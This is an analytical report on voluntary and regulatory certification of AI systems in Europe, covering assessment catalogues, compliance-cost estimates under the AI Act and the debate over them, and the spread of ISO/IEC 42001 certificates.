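The researchers found the procedure thorough but time-consuming, partly because some questions were nearly duplicates, and they wanted more guidance on how to answer. They don't report how many hours it took. They also considered two alternatives. The full catalogue behind TÜV AUSTRIA's method wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't use it. European public audit institutions had published their full catalogue, which might be quicker to use but gives an inexperienced assessor less step-by-step help.

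For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), the same team rebuilt the software so that they could fix the problems they found. The rebuilt copy of the original was right about 54% of the time. Closer testing showed that its average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated four possible answers equally likely. This could not be seen from the accuracy figure in the documentation.

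They then enlarged the model, added another set of images and changed the training. They also labelled the faces by gender, race and age, because the original data lacked these labels and a fairness analysis was impossible without them. After a second assessment, they concluded that the new version met the catalogue's requirements for both areas.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
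| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy gap by gender | not reported | 3.6 points |
| Largest accuracy gap by race | not reported | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | not reported | 45.6% |

The catalogue improved the software, which is probably the strongest result of the two trials. The pass is much less convincing, because the team used a minimum accuracy of 60% and called the gaps by gender and race acceptable without explaining why those were the right limits. If the limit for the racial gap had been five points, the system would have failed.

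The result for older people is worse. Every other age group had an accuracy above 68%, so the gap is more than 22 points. The researchers disclose this and say they couldn't find more training images of people over 70, who weren't the installation's main audience. They also say that other uses would require a fix before certification. Accepting the gap may be reasonable for an art installation, but a certificate that just said "fairness: passed" would badly mislead anyone who reused the software elsewhere.

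The choice of reliability metric is also questionable, because the team treats a rise in confidence as an improvement. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all predictions, the new version is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time. An assessor who compared confidence with accuracy would have flagged this problem, which the chosen metrics don't reveal.

### The ZHAW scheme: more testing, no fairness yet

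In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues at the Swiss university ZHAW and the certification company CertX have tried to connect general requirements to technical tests. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". These can be a process the firm must have, a document it must keep or a technical method it must apply.

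The version they describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Human oversight has 62 of the objectives, while safety has only two. The team also identified 95 technical methods for testing AI models and chose about 50 of them for trials, using criteria such as relevance and the computing power required.

Forster and colleagues tried the workflow on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They consider the scheme effective and adaptable, but they give no verdict on either system and no figures for time or money. The trials therefore show that the tools can run on real applications, but not whether the scheme can distinguish good systems from bad ones.

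Despite the many tests, the applicant still makes some of the main choices. Under one objective, the applicant defines its own performance metrics, states the performance it expects and justifies its selection. The certifier can reject a poor justification, but the scheme contains no number to judge it against. The scheme did not yet cover fairness, for which the researchers note there are no universally accepted metrics. They started with reliability and transparency because those were easier to automate.

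### When criteria conflict

Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk. Under VDE's method, a firm gets better privacy grades the less personal information its dataset reveals. Removing the details that a fairness test needs could therefore raise the firm's privacy grade but make a good fairness grade harder to earn.

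VDE gives each value its own letter rating and leaves buyers to weigh conflicts between values. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires the assessor to address such conflicts in the final step, and Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of security conflicting with transparency. Neither approach specifies which value should take priority. Separate ratings are more useful to a buyer with clear priorities, while a pass-or-fail verdict requires someone to make the trade-off and justify it in writing.

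### Evidence from the firm being assessed

Most of the evidence comes from the firm applying for the certificate. In the ZHAW scheme, the applicant also makes the first assessment of how risky its system is, which the certifier then checks. The Fraunhofer catalogue relies mainly on documents and, as Autischer and colleagues found, never directly addresses the code. This helps firms protect trade secrets, but an assessor who works only from documents can miss a problem like the 27% confidence level, which the team found only by running the model.

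The art installation also shows that testing isn't automatically independent. The same team built the improved model, chose the limits and judged the result. The team also created the demographic labels behind its fairness figures, using another image-analysis program, FairFace, so errors in those labels could hide or exaggerate a gap between groups.

Better tools for looking inside models may not solve this soon. In one of the two studies that Fresz, Brajovic and Huber summarise, 15 interviews with experts suggested that explanation methods can reveal errors such as bias, but can't establish that a model is safe to use. They expect certification to rely mainly on checking how firms develop their systems. The Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* states the assumption behind such checks, that good processes lead to good applications.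 That is often true, but an assessor of a hiring tool could offer far more reassurance by also testing it on a few thousand CVs that the firm had never seen.

### Updates and borrowed models

VDE's specification deals with changes after certification through monitoring indicators. A firm that checks its model continuously gets a better reliability grade than one that tests it occasionally, but these grades describe the firm's arrangements for catching problems and don't show that a retrained tool is as fair as the version that passed. The Fraunhofer catalogue treats change as a separate risk, called "control of dynamics", in five of its six areas, all except autonomy and control.

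ZHAW's approach is the most practical of the three. Any change to the model's code or data automatically triggers training and new tests, so a firm or certifier could compare versions without starting again. This can catch a drop in any metric already in the scheme. It works less well for human oversight, which Forster and colleagues find hard to automate. If the applicants change while the code and data stay the same, only monitoring during use will reveal any resulting problem.

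Assessment gets harder still when the firm builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The firm may not know what data the supplier used, who labelled it or whether anyone checked it for bias. Forster and colleagues add that such models behave differently in different contexts and that their output is hard to score objectively. The researchers expect to need new requirements and methods to assess these models.

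Under VDE's rules, if the parts of a product get different grades on an indicator, the worst one counts. VDE also lets a supplier prove the grades for its own component, and the firm that uses the component can then rely on them without checking again. Suppose the CV-screening tool uses a language model whose maker discloses nothing about bias in its training data. The tool's grade for that indicator falls from B to G, and fairness during development falls from C to D. The three criteria now score 3, 0 and 1, which average 1.33, so the overall fairness grade is still B.

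A supplier's proof would help with questions about the training data, but it couldn't show how the model ranks CVs in this tool, with this firm's instructions. For that, an assessor can test the finished product on realistic job applications without seeing the training data. If the supplier updates its model, the tool may rank people differently even though the firm hasn't changed anything. The firm would therefore need advance notice of updates or a fixed version of the model, and would have to repeat the tests before switching to a new version.

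## What certification costs a firm

When an assessor examines a single AI system, most of the cost is the assessor's fee. A firm that first has to build a quality management system pays far more, mostly to set it up and run it. According to the best-documented European figures, a ten-person firm with one product and no quality management system would spend roughly €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, about a quarter of it on assessors. A large firm with many products could pay less than half as much per product.

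These figures are based on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared for the European Commission. They finished it in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the AI Act, so its numbers are forecasts of what firms would pay under rules that didn't yet exist. Lobbyists and journalists still quote them.

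### Assessors, quality systems and yearly checks

The simplest route is for an assessor to examine one system once. The firm first writes a technical file, which Renda and colleagues expect to take 150 hours, a figure originally used for laptops. At their wage of €32 an hour, the file costs €4,800. The assessor then spends 16 hours reading the file, 14 auditing data and records, and 19 testing the system. Reading and testing cost €400 an hour and auditing costs €300, so the assessor's fee is €18,200 and the total, including the file, is €23,000. If the AI is part of a product that an assessor already has to examine, the two procedures can share some work, and the AI's part costs €16,800.

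Comparable certificates for IT security cost somewhat more. A French certificate costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes about three months, while a Dutch one costs €40,000 on average and takes up to two months. The hourly rates come mainly from medical-device assessors. None of these prices is from TÜV AUSTRIA, IEEE or another AI scheme, so they show only the likely scale of a fee for AI certification.

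Renda and colleagues doubted that assessors would offer this examination for AI. Assessors of medical devices rarely examine software this way, because they can't test it exhaustively and fear liability for defects they miss. They usually audit the firm's quality management system instead (its rules for developing, testing and monitoring products) and then review each product's documents. The table gives the estimates for a firm with 100 employees and one product.

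| | No quality system yet | Quality system in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training and documentation | €4,800 | €4,270 |
| Audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security: set-up and audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Documenting and reviewing the product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
| Total one-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
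| Yearly cost | €71,400 | €71,400 |

Most of these numbers come from Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who based them on medical devices. Six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey thought these estimates were the most realistic. They imply a very long first audit, with 21 to 42 auditor-days for the quality system alone at the quoted €1,550 a day.

The yearly cost is €9,000 for two auditors to visit for two days and €62,400 for a full-time employee to keep the system up to date. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with an existing quality system would employ that person anyway, yet they include the full €62,400 in its costs. Without that expense, such a firm would pay €9,000 a year.

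ISO/IEC 42001 didn't exist in 2021, although the study predicted a standard of this kind. The closest equivalent in the table is the cost of setting up, documenting and auditing a quality system and training staff to use it. This is about €117,000 to €230,000 for a 100-person firm starting from nothing, and €42,000 to €75,000 for one that already has a suitable system. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because they are based on ISO 9001 and medical-device practice.

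Updates can add a lot to the cost of certification. If a firm retrains its hiring software and the assessor repeats only the 19 hours of testing, each update costs €7,600. Four complete examinations a year would cost €92,000, more than running a quality system for a year. Workshop participants who preferred the quality-system route gave frequent updates as one reason. Renda and colleagues do not estimate the value of the sales a firm loses while it waits for a certificate.

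### The cost of meeting the requirements

A firm also has to bring its system up to the required standard. Renda and colleagues estimated this cost with the Standard Cost Model, which governments use to estimate the burden of regulation. The model divides each duty into tasks, such as checking data or holding meetings, and estimates how many minutes a normally efficient firm needs for each. It then multiplies the minutes by a wage and adds the cost of any purchases and extra staff.

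The reference system costs €170,000 to develop. The five requirements come from the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which preceded the AI Act.

| Requirement | Hours of work | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €29,277 |

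The total is about 17% of the development cost. The 343 hours account for only €10,977 of it. Most of the rest is €12,800 a year for a fifth of a data scientist's time and €5,000 for outside security testing.

The model scales these costs in proportion to the price of the system, so a €340,000 system counts as two units and a €34,000 one as a fifth of a unit. This makes it easy to estimate a total across Europe, but it is unrealistic for a cheap product, because even a small developer has to read all the rules.

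Two other choices probably make the estimate too low. Experts told the team that €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, but the team kept it because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector. If the wage were twice as high, the 343 hours would cost €11,000 more, and the employee who maintains the quality system would cost €62,400 more a year. The study also leaves out legal and consultancy fees. Lawyers' rates ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so a firm that needed 40 hours of advice would pay €10,000 to €64,000.

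### What firms would do anyway

A firm that sells hiring software has to check that it works, even if nobody requires it to. Cost studies call such work "business as usual" and subtract it from the total. Renda and colleagues capped this discount at half the cost and used the amount of data in each industry to estimate how prepared its firms were. IT firms got the full 50% discount from the start, while transport firms began with under 6% and caught up gradually. They expected the average discount to reach 36% by 2025, which would leave a cost of €18,629 for the reference system. The method is crude because a transport company with little data may still test its software carefully.

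The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) used the same estimates but estimated a much lower cost to suppliers, €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It counted only the first three requirements as normal supplier costs, which together come to about €10,000, and subtracted what firms would spend on them anyway. It assumed that any competent firm already ensures robustness and accuracy, and it counted human oversight as a cost to the customer of €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

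The Commission's treatment of robustness seems too generous. The €10,733 includes the outside security testing, which many small firms presumably skip.

The impact assessment also considered a voluntary EU label. Meeting its requirements would have cost about as much as meeting the legal ones, but with less paperwork. Firms would have paid no assessor's fee, because they would have checked their own systems, with authorities monitoring them afterwards. The total cost for Europe depended on how many firms would want the label, which nobody knew, so the European Commission put it at anywhere from nothing to about €3 billion.

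### How €2.4 billion became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

The €31 billion almost certainly comes from a table in the CEPS study, where the upper cost estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. These estimates show what Europe would pay if every AI system had to meet all five requirements and no firm already did any of the work.

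| Share of AI covered | Business as usual subtracted? | EU cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| 35% | No | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |

The share of AI that counts as high-risk explains nearly all of the difference. The study team's reply to Mueller, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), objects on this point because the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. It also objects that Mueller ignored business as usual, but the last two rows show that this matters much less to the total.

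Mueller replied to Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the economy were exposed. He was right that 10% was an assumption, and CEPS accepts that researchers could challenge it. But the law covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers AI that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not software that plans school timetables. Even 35% gives only €11 billion, which is too little to support his headline figure.

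These totals exclude outside assessment. Adding the study's estimate for it raises the €2.4 billion total to €4.4 billion, assuming every high-risk system needs an examination. The totals also use the higher of the study's two forecasts for the AI market. With the lower forecast, the €2.4 billion would be about €1 billion.

In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller warned that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000, which he said would consume about 40% of its profits. CEPS replied that the study he drew on gave €193,000 to €330,000 for set-up and €71,400 a year for maintenance. But the study also gives a first-year total of €401,450, which combines the top of that range with one year's maintenance. Mueller wrongly applied this total, the worst case for a firm of 100 people, to a firm of up to 50.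 For a firm of 50, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000.

The Commission also told Tech Monitor that building a quality system from scratch would be "truly exceptional", because most affected companies already had one. Its staff gave a similar reason for leaving the cost out of the impact assessment, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The claim is plausible for makers of medical devices but much less so for a start-up selling hiring software. Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have a quality system.

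Requirements can be cheap for careful firms and expensive for careless ones, so Mueller was wrong to conclude that the law is unnecessary if firms already do most of what it requires. A certificate can distinguish careful firms from careless ones only if their costs differ in this way.

### Estimates since the law passed

Newer figures are higher, but they are not independent of the older ones. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) writes in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a 50-person firm making a high-risk product faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year. She heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that was campaigning to postpone and loosen the rules.

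Her lower figure is the 2021 study's upper estimate for a firm of that size, which already includes the first year's running costs. For the higher one, she cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which lists €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, but half of that is a yearly expense, so it is hard to see how the whole sum can be an initial cost with a further €150,000 a year on top.

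DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The 2021 study's upper global forecast for 2025 is also €3.3 billion, of which the EU's share was €726 million. If the estimate comes from that forecast, it is more than four times too high for Europe. Whatever its source, it doesn't support the €31 billion in the article's headline as an annual cost.

Bonefeld-Dahl's examples are more informative than her totals. One manufacturer developed an AI camera because animals kept triggering its safety barriers and stopping production at night. It abandoned the project after reviewing the documentation, bias evidence, security tests and monitoring that the AI Act would require. The case comes from a lobby group and doesn't show how common such decisions are, but it illustrates a cost that the 2021 model leaves out, the value of products that firms never finish.

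The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the changes simplify the law but keep its main provisions. The Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028. In October, the Korean journalist 송 still gave the cost as about €29,300 a year per system, the 2021 figure (*EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, 2026).

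Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly give the EU more time. The delay gives stand-alone systems sixteen months beyond their original deadline of August 2026. A firm that put off building a quality system for that long would avoid about €95,000 in running costs, on the study's figures, but would still have to pay for the set-up.

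### A small firm and a large one

Renda and colleagues adapted the estimates to smaller firms by treating half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and letting the other half rise with the number of employees. In their estimates, the annual audit and the full-time compliance employee cost the same whatever the firm's size.

This formula gives the figures below for a ten-person firm with one product. The large firm has 1,000 employees and fifty products. Because the formula only covers firms with up to 100 employees, the large firm is assumed to pay ten times what a 100-person firm would for its quality and security systems, plus the full cost of documenting and reviewing each product. This probably overstates its costs, because the estimate includes no discount for size. Both firms start without a quality system.

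| First-year cost | Ten people, one product | 1,000 people, fifty products |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and auditing the systems | €98,000–160,000 | €1.8–2.9 million |
| Maintenance and annual audit | €71,400 | €714,000 |
| Documenting and reviewing products | €7,000–21,000 | €0.7–1.9 million |
| Total | €177,000–252,000 | €3.2–5.5 million |
| Cost per product | €177,000–252,000 | €63,000–110,000 |

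The small firm pays two to three times as much per product as the large firm. If the large firm already has a quality system and the staff to run it, its cost falls to between €36,000 and €67,000 per product, and the small firm pays roughly four to five times as much. Meeting the five requirements would add up to €29,277 per product for either firm, though this may count some documentation twice. With that included, certification costs the small firm more than the €170,000 it spent developing the product.

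The small firm's cost depends heavily on the assumption that one employee works full-time on compliance, which few ten-person firms would choose. If someone did the job one day a week, the first-year cost would fall by about €50,000, to between €127,000 and €202,000. Small firms could also share systems for testing and legal advice, as some participants suggested to Renda and colleagues.

The Commission's plan to help small firms included asking assessors to charge them less. But assessors receive about €46,000 to €67,000 of the ten-person firm's original bill, so even halving their fees would reduce the bill by only about an eighth. Ready-made templates and shared test facilities would probably help more, because they reduce the work the firm has to do itself.

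## Why most firms stayed away and why ISO/IEC 42001 was the exception

Most firms probably went without AI certificates because their customers weren't asking for them. Cost seems to have mattered too, mainly to small firms. Nobody appears to have surveyed the firms that decided against a certificate, so these conclusions are inferences from expert opinion, a few interviews and the one AI certificate that the largest AI companies have chosen to get, which is for ISO/IEC 42001. This management-system standard for AI came out in December 2023. AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all hold the certificate, but probably only a few hundred existed worldwide in mid-2026.

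The puzzle is why a scheme like Malta's could open and get no applicants.

### What the studies asked

RAND Europe came closest to studying the question in its 2022 report on 36 labels, codes of conduct and other voluntary schemes for AI. It reviewed the literature, ran a crowdsourcing exercise with experts and conducted interviews. Microsoft paid for the work, but RAND Europe kept full editorial control. It found that many of the schemes had "yet to gain widespread acceptance and use".

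They also listed obstacles. The cost and burden of an assessment could put firms off, especially small ones. The large number of schemes could confuse firms and consumers and so reduce trust. It was also difficult to give firms an incentive to join a voluntary scheme. Most of these findings are sensible predictions from people who knew the field, but we can't tell from them how many firms considered and rejected a scheme for any of these reasons.

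McCormack and colleagues conducted fifteen one-hour interviews about the difficulties of assessing AI in general. The interviewees' employers ranged from a company with 10 to 50 staff to one with more than 100,000, and all already used AI in their core business.

| Problem raised | People, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Firms rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| There are no AI-specific standards for trustworthiness | 11 |
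| There are too few tools for assessing AI | 8 |
| Firms lack the time or resources to test for bias | 6 |
| Fairness conflicts with profit | 6 |
| The AI Act's effects are confusing | 5 |

These numbers show which complaints came up often. They can't show which of them, if any, stopped a firm from applying for a certificate.

In the July 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten laws, standards, labels and other instruments, using public documents. They accept that certification may change nothing if buyers don't care enough, and that many purchases still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. This concession is more credible because they want independent certification to spread, which gives them a reason to blame the design of existing schemes rather than a lack of interest.

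### Cost and weak demand

In 2021, it was estimated that it would cost about €23,000 for an assessor to examine one AI system, and that a ten-person firm that first had to build a quality system would pay roughly ten times as much. Such sums plausibly put small firms off. Some firms don't even do cheaper work such as testing for bias, for which six of the fifteen professionals complained they had too little time or money.

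Whether a certificate is too expensive depends on how much profit it protects, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate costs a small firm €50,000 a year. The firm expects to win ten contracts a year, each worth €20,000 in profit, but will lose any contract where the buyer insists on a certificate it doesn't have. The certificate pays for itself only if at least three of the ten buyers insist. A large firm with 1,000 such contracts pays €500,000 a year because it has more to audit, but it breaks even if only 25 buyers, or one in forty, insist.

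If no buyer insists on a certificate, neither firm has a commercial reason to pay even €1,000 for one. A subsidy would help the small firm if two of its ten buyers wanted a certificate, but it would achieve little if none did. When a scheme has no applicants, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the cause is cost or weak demand, because both have the same effect.

The evidence for weak demand is indirect but fairly consistent. The people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought companies tended to do the minimum the law required. A senior data analyst said that in finance and insurance, analysts show senior managers several versions of a model, which differ in profitability and bias, and the managers choose mainly by projected profit. Managers who think like this won't pay for a fairness certificate unless a customer or a regulator makes them.

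British figures also suggest that firms are willing to spend money on checking AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK market for AI assurance at more than 520 companies and about £1 billion in gross value added in 2024. Assurance here includes any service that helps to show an AI system works as intended, but third-party assurers, who verify systems independently, were a relatively small part of that market. Firms seem able to afford some checks but to lack a reason to pay for independent ones.

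A yearly count of tenders for AI systems that ask for a certificate would measure demand much better than any of the evidence above, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Unknown labels and unsettled criteria

A certificate becomes more valuable as more buyers recognise it. In 2023, a firm looking at Adra-e's list of 39 initiatives couldn't know which, if any, its customers would recognise in five years. It made sense to wait until one scheme became the clear leader, but no scheme could become the leader if every firm waited.

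RAND Europe's worry about too many schemes therefore has a plausible mechanism, but the long list of initiatives overstates the choice firms had, because few of them offered a certificate that firms could get. For a software company in Vienna or Valletta, the bigger problem was probably that its customers had never heard of any of the certificates.

Many of the schemes also had no settled criteria. Eleven of the fifteen professionals said that AI-specific standards for trustworthiness were missing, which was the most common complaint directly relevant to certification. According to RAND Europe, such standards are hard to write partly because an AI system's effects depend on its goals and the organisation using it, as well as on the technology. For example, the same face-recognition software might unlock a phone or pick suspects out of a crowd.

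Vague criteria discourage firms, which can't predict whether they will pass, and buyers, who can't tell what a certificate means. Two interviewees wanted certificates that could be validated with numbers, and three thought that ISO standards were no longer enough and that AI needed real-time technical checks.

### Fear of disclosure

An honest assessment records a firm's weaknesses, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a risk the firm has documented but not fixed can damage it more than one it never acknowledged. Suppose an assessor finds that a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, and the vendor fixes only part of the problem before launch. If a rejected applicant sues and obtains the audit file, the vendor has to explain why it went ahead, while a competitor that never assessed its tool has no such file to explain.

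The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper cites a review of research on responsible AI and gives no example of a firm that refused certification for this reason. It is also mainly about published documents that describe a model's limitations, whereas a certifier normally shares its detailed findings only with the client. That reduces the exposure to competitors, though perhaps not to courts. An audit file may also help a defendant by showing that the firm took reasonable care.

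### Waiting for the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, just as the first schemes were looking for customers. Firms that expected the law to set requirements had a good reason not to pay for private certification first. TRUSTIFAI, which markets the Austrian certificate, has told firms not to wait for the official European standards, which suggests that some potential customers were waiting.

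Five interviewees were also confused about how the AI Act would affect them. But waiting for the law can't fully explain why Malta's scheme had no applicants. Most of the period without applicants came before the Commission proposed the Act, although the Commission had already discussed binding rules in its 2020 white paper.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a firm

Some firms did pay for ISO/IEC 42001, which makes it useful for testing these explanations. According to CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. KPMG (2025), which sells advice on the subject, also lists managing data quality and considering ethical, legal and social concerns.

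The vendor of a hiring tool would have to put someone in charge of it, work out how it could harm applicants, record what it decided to do about those harms, monitor the results and act on complaints. An auditor then checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them. The auditor doesn't have to test the tool on any CVs, so a vendor could hold the certificate and still sell a tool that treats women unfairly.

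CEPA likewise points out that certifying the best-known holders doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

For example, the Danish company Auditdata (2026) received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in April 2026. The certificate covers the company's use of AI in developing, operating and improving its products, in consulting and in internal processes, but states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". Auditdata may therefore advertise that it manages AI according to the standard, but it may not put a mark on its software that implies the software has been tested.

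The scope also refers to a "Statement of Applicability" from March 2026. In this kind of standard, the statement lists which of the standard's controls a firm applies and justifies leaving out the rest. Two firms with the same certificate may therefore have quite different controls in place, so a careful buyer would ask for the statement as well.

Large companies often certify only part of what they do. When AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services:

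- Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models;
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work;
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents;
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

A customer using some other AWS product can't assume the auditors looked at how AWS manages it. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

### Rules for the auditors

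AWS received its certificate eight months before ISO (2025) published the first international standard for auditors of such systems, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. The standard adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers are meant to follow it, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess them.

Accreditation started before the new rules. According to Explore Agentic, a little-known website about AI, the American accreditation body ANAB accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman, in 2024. BSI, the British standards and certification company, announced accreditation from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies in November 2025, though CEPA dates the British one to January 2026. BSI added American accreditation in March 2026. DQS, a German certifier, also got its accreditation from ANAB, so a certificate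 issued by a German company may depend on American oversight.

Explore Agentic also reports that KPMG Australia was the first organisation in the world to get the certificate, after an audit by BSI. If so, BSI issued the certificate before the British and Dutch bodies had accredited BSI for this work. The audit may still have been sound, but buyers comparing an early certificate with a recent one should check who, if anyone, had accredited the certifier at the time.

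Even with better rules for auditors, firms still pay the auditors who assess them. Some of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed described problems with audits for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. They said auditors sometimes discussed compliance with the client before writing up their official findings, which gave the client a chance to influence the report. Employees' bonuses could depend on getting the certificate. Interviewees also said that audits tended to focus more on whether documents existed than on whether they were any good. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same type of audit, so it probably has at least some of these problems.

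### How many organisations hold the certificate

CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. One of them paid for RAND Europe's study of why such schemes struggled. No European scheme for certifying AI systems is known to have attracted customers of this size.

The total is much less certain. The only worldwide estimate for mid-2026, about 350 organisations, comes from NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells training for the standard's auditors. The post attributes the figure to unnamed "industry compilations". Explore Agentic gives two earlier figures but is no more authoritative. BSI (2026), which is in a better position to know, gave no number.

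| Date | Holders worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About 16 AI companies | Explore Agentic |
| January 2026 | Just over 100 organisations | Explore Agentic |
| April 2026 | "Only a small number" | BSI |
| Mid-2026 | About 350 organisations | NovelVista |

The first row counts only AI companies, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, if the later figures are roughly right, the number tripled in about six months.

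The ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates, should eventually provide a total for ISO/IEC 42001. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by the international association of accreditation bodies, the edition released in October 2026 was the first to cover the standard. The announcement gives totals for the most popular standards, such as 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The survey counts only accredited certificates valid at the end of 2025, so it will miss growth in 2026 and any certificates from unaccredited bodies.

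There is no reliable European total either, only individual cases such as Auditdata and KPMG's Spanish firm. In June 2026 the accountancy firm Grant Thornton Austria described itself in *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026) as one of the country's pioneers in AI management systems. Just outside the EU, the technology group Dynascale was thought to be the first holder on the Isle of Man, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). That companies publicise being early suggests the certificate is still rare.

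Even if NovelVista's estimate of 350 certified organisations is right, that is very few compared with the 96,709 certificates that GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports for ISO/IEC 27001. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by the Estonian standards body, reports that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. If all 350 organisations were European, they would be a negligible share of those enterprises. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception because important companies wanted it and the number of certified organisations is growing, but most firms have stayed away from it too.

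### Advisers among the early customers

Many of the known certificate holders sell advice. KPMG International (2025) announced its own certificate on the last day of 2025, after KPMG firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had got theirs. KPMG's Canadian firm followed in 2026. One brand therefore accounts for at least six certificates, and counting them separately makes the standard look more widespread than it is. Other holders include Grant Thornton Austria, an accountancy firm, and Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity consultancy that BSI certified in April 2026.

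Unlike a maker of hiring software, these firms advise clients on AI governance, which gives them an additional reason to get certified. KPMG (2026) said that boards and regulators were increasingly asking how companies govern AI, and that certification had given its Canadian firm practical experience to share with clients facing the same questions. IT Brief Australia describes a wider trend of service providers wanting to show that they follow their own recommendations.

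A consultancy gets certified partly to train its staff and partly to advertise its services. Those are good reasons, but they make the early growth weaker evidence that buyers of AI products want certificates. Certification among cloud and AI companies is better evidence, because they sell the products themselves.

### Which explanations fit

Cost alone can't explain why firms stayed away. Microsoft and Google could have afforded any of the European certificates, and ISO/IEC 42001, which they chose, isn't especially cheap. On the 2021 estimates, even a 100-person firm that already has a suitable quality system would pay roughly two to three times as much for this certification as for an assessor's examination of one product.

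A management-system certificate can cost less for a firm with many products, because it can cover several at once, as AWS's does. Examining fifty products separately at €23,000 each would cost €1.15 million. Firms that already have an information security certificate can save more by combining the audits. For example, the British Assessment Bureau audited Dynascale against ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 together. However, the standard's broad scope also means that a certificate provides little information about any one product.

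Cost remains a good explanation for why small firms stayed away. A large company can justify paying for certification if only a small share of its customers care about it, as in the example above, so we can infer very little from its decision about whether a start-up with ten clients could afford to do the same. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle with the cost and complexity of hiring consultants and auditors, particularly if they also need to follow a separate European standard.

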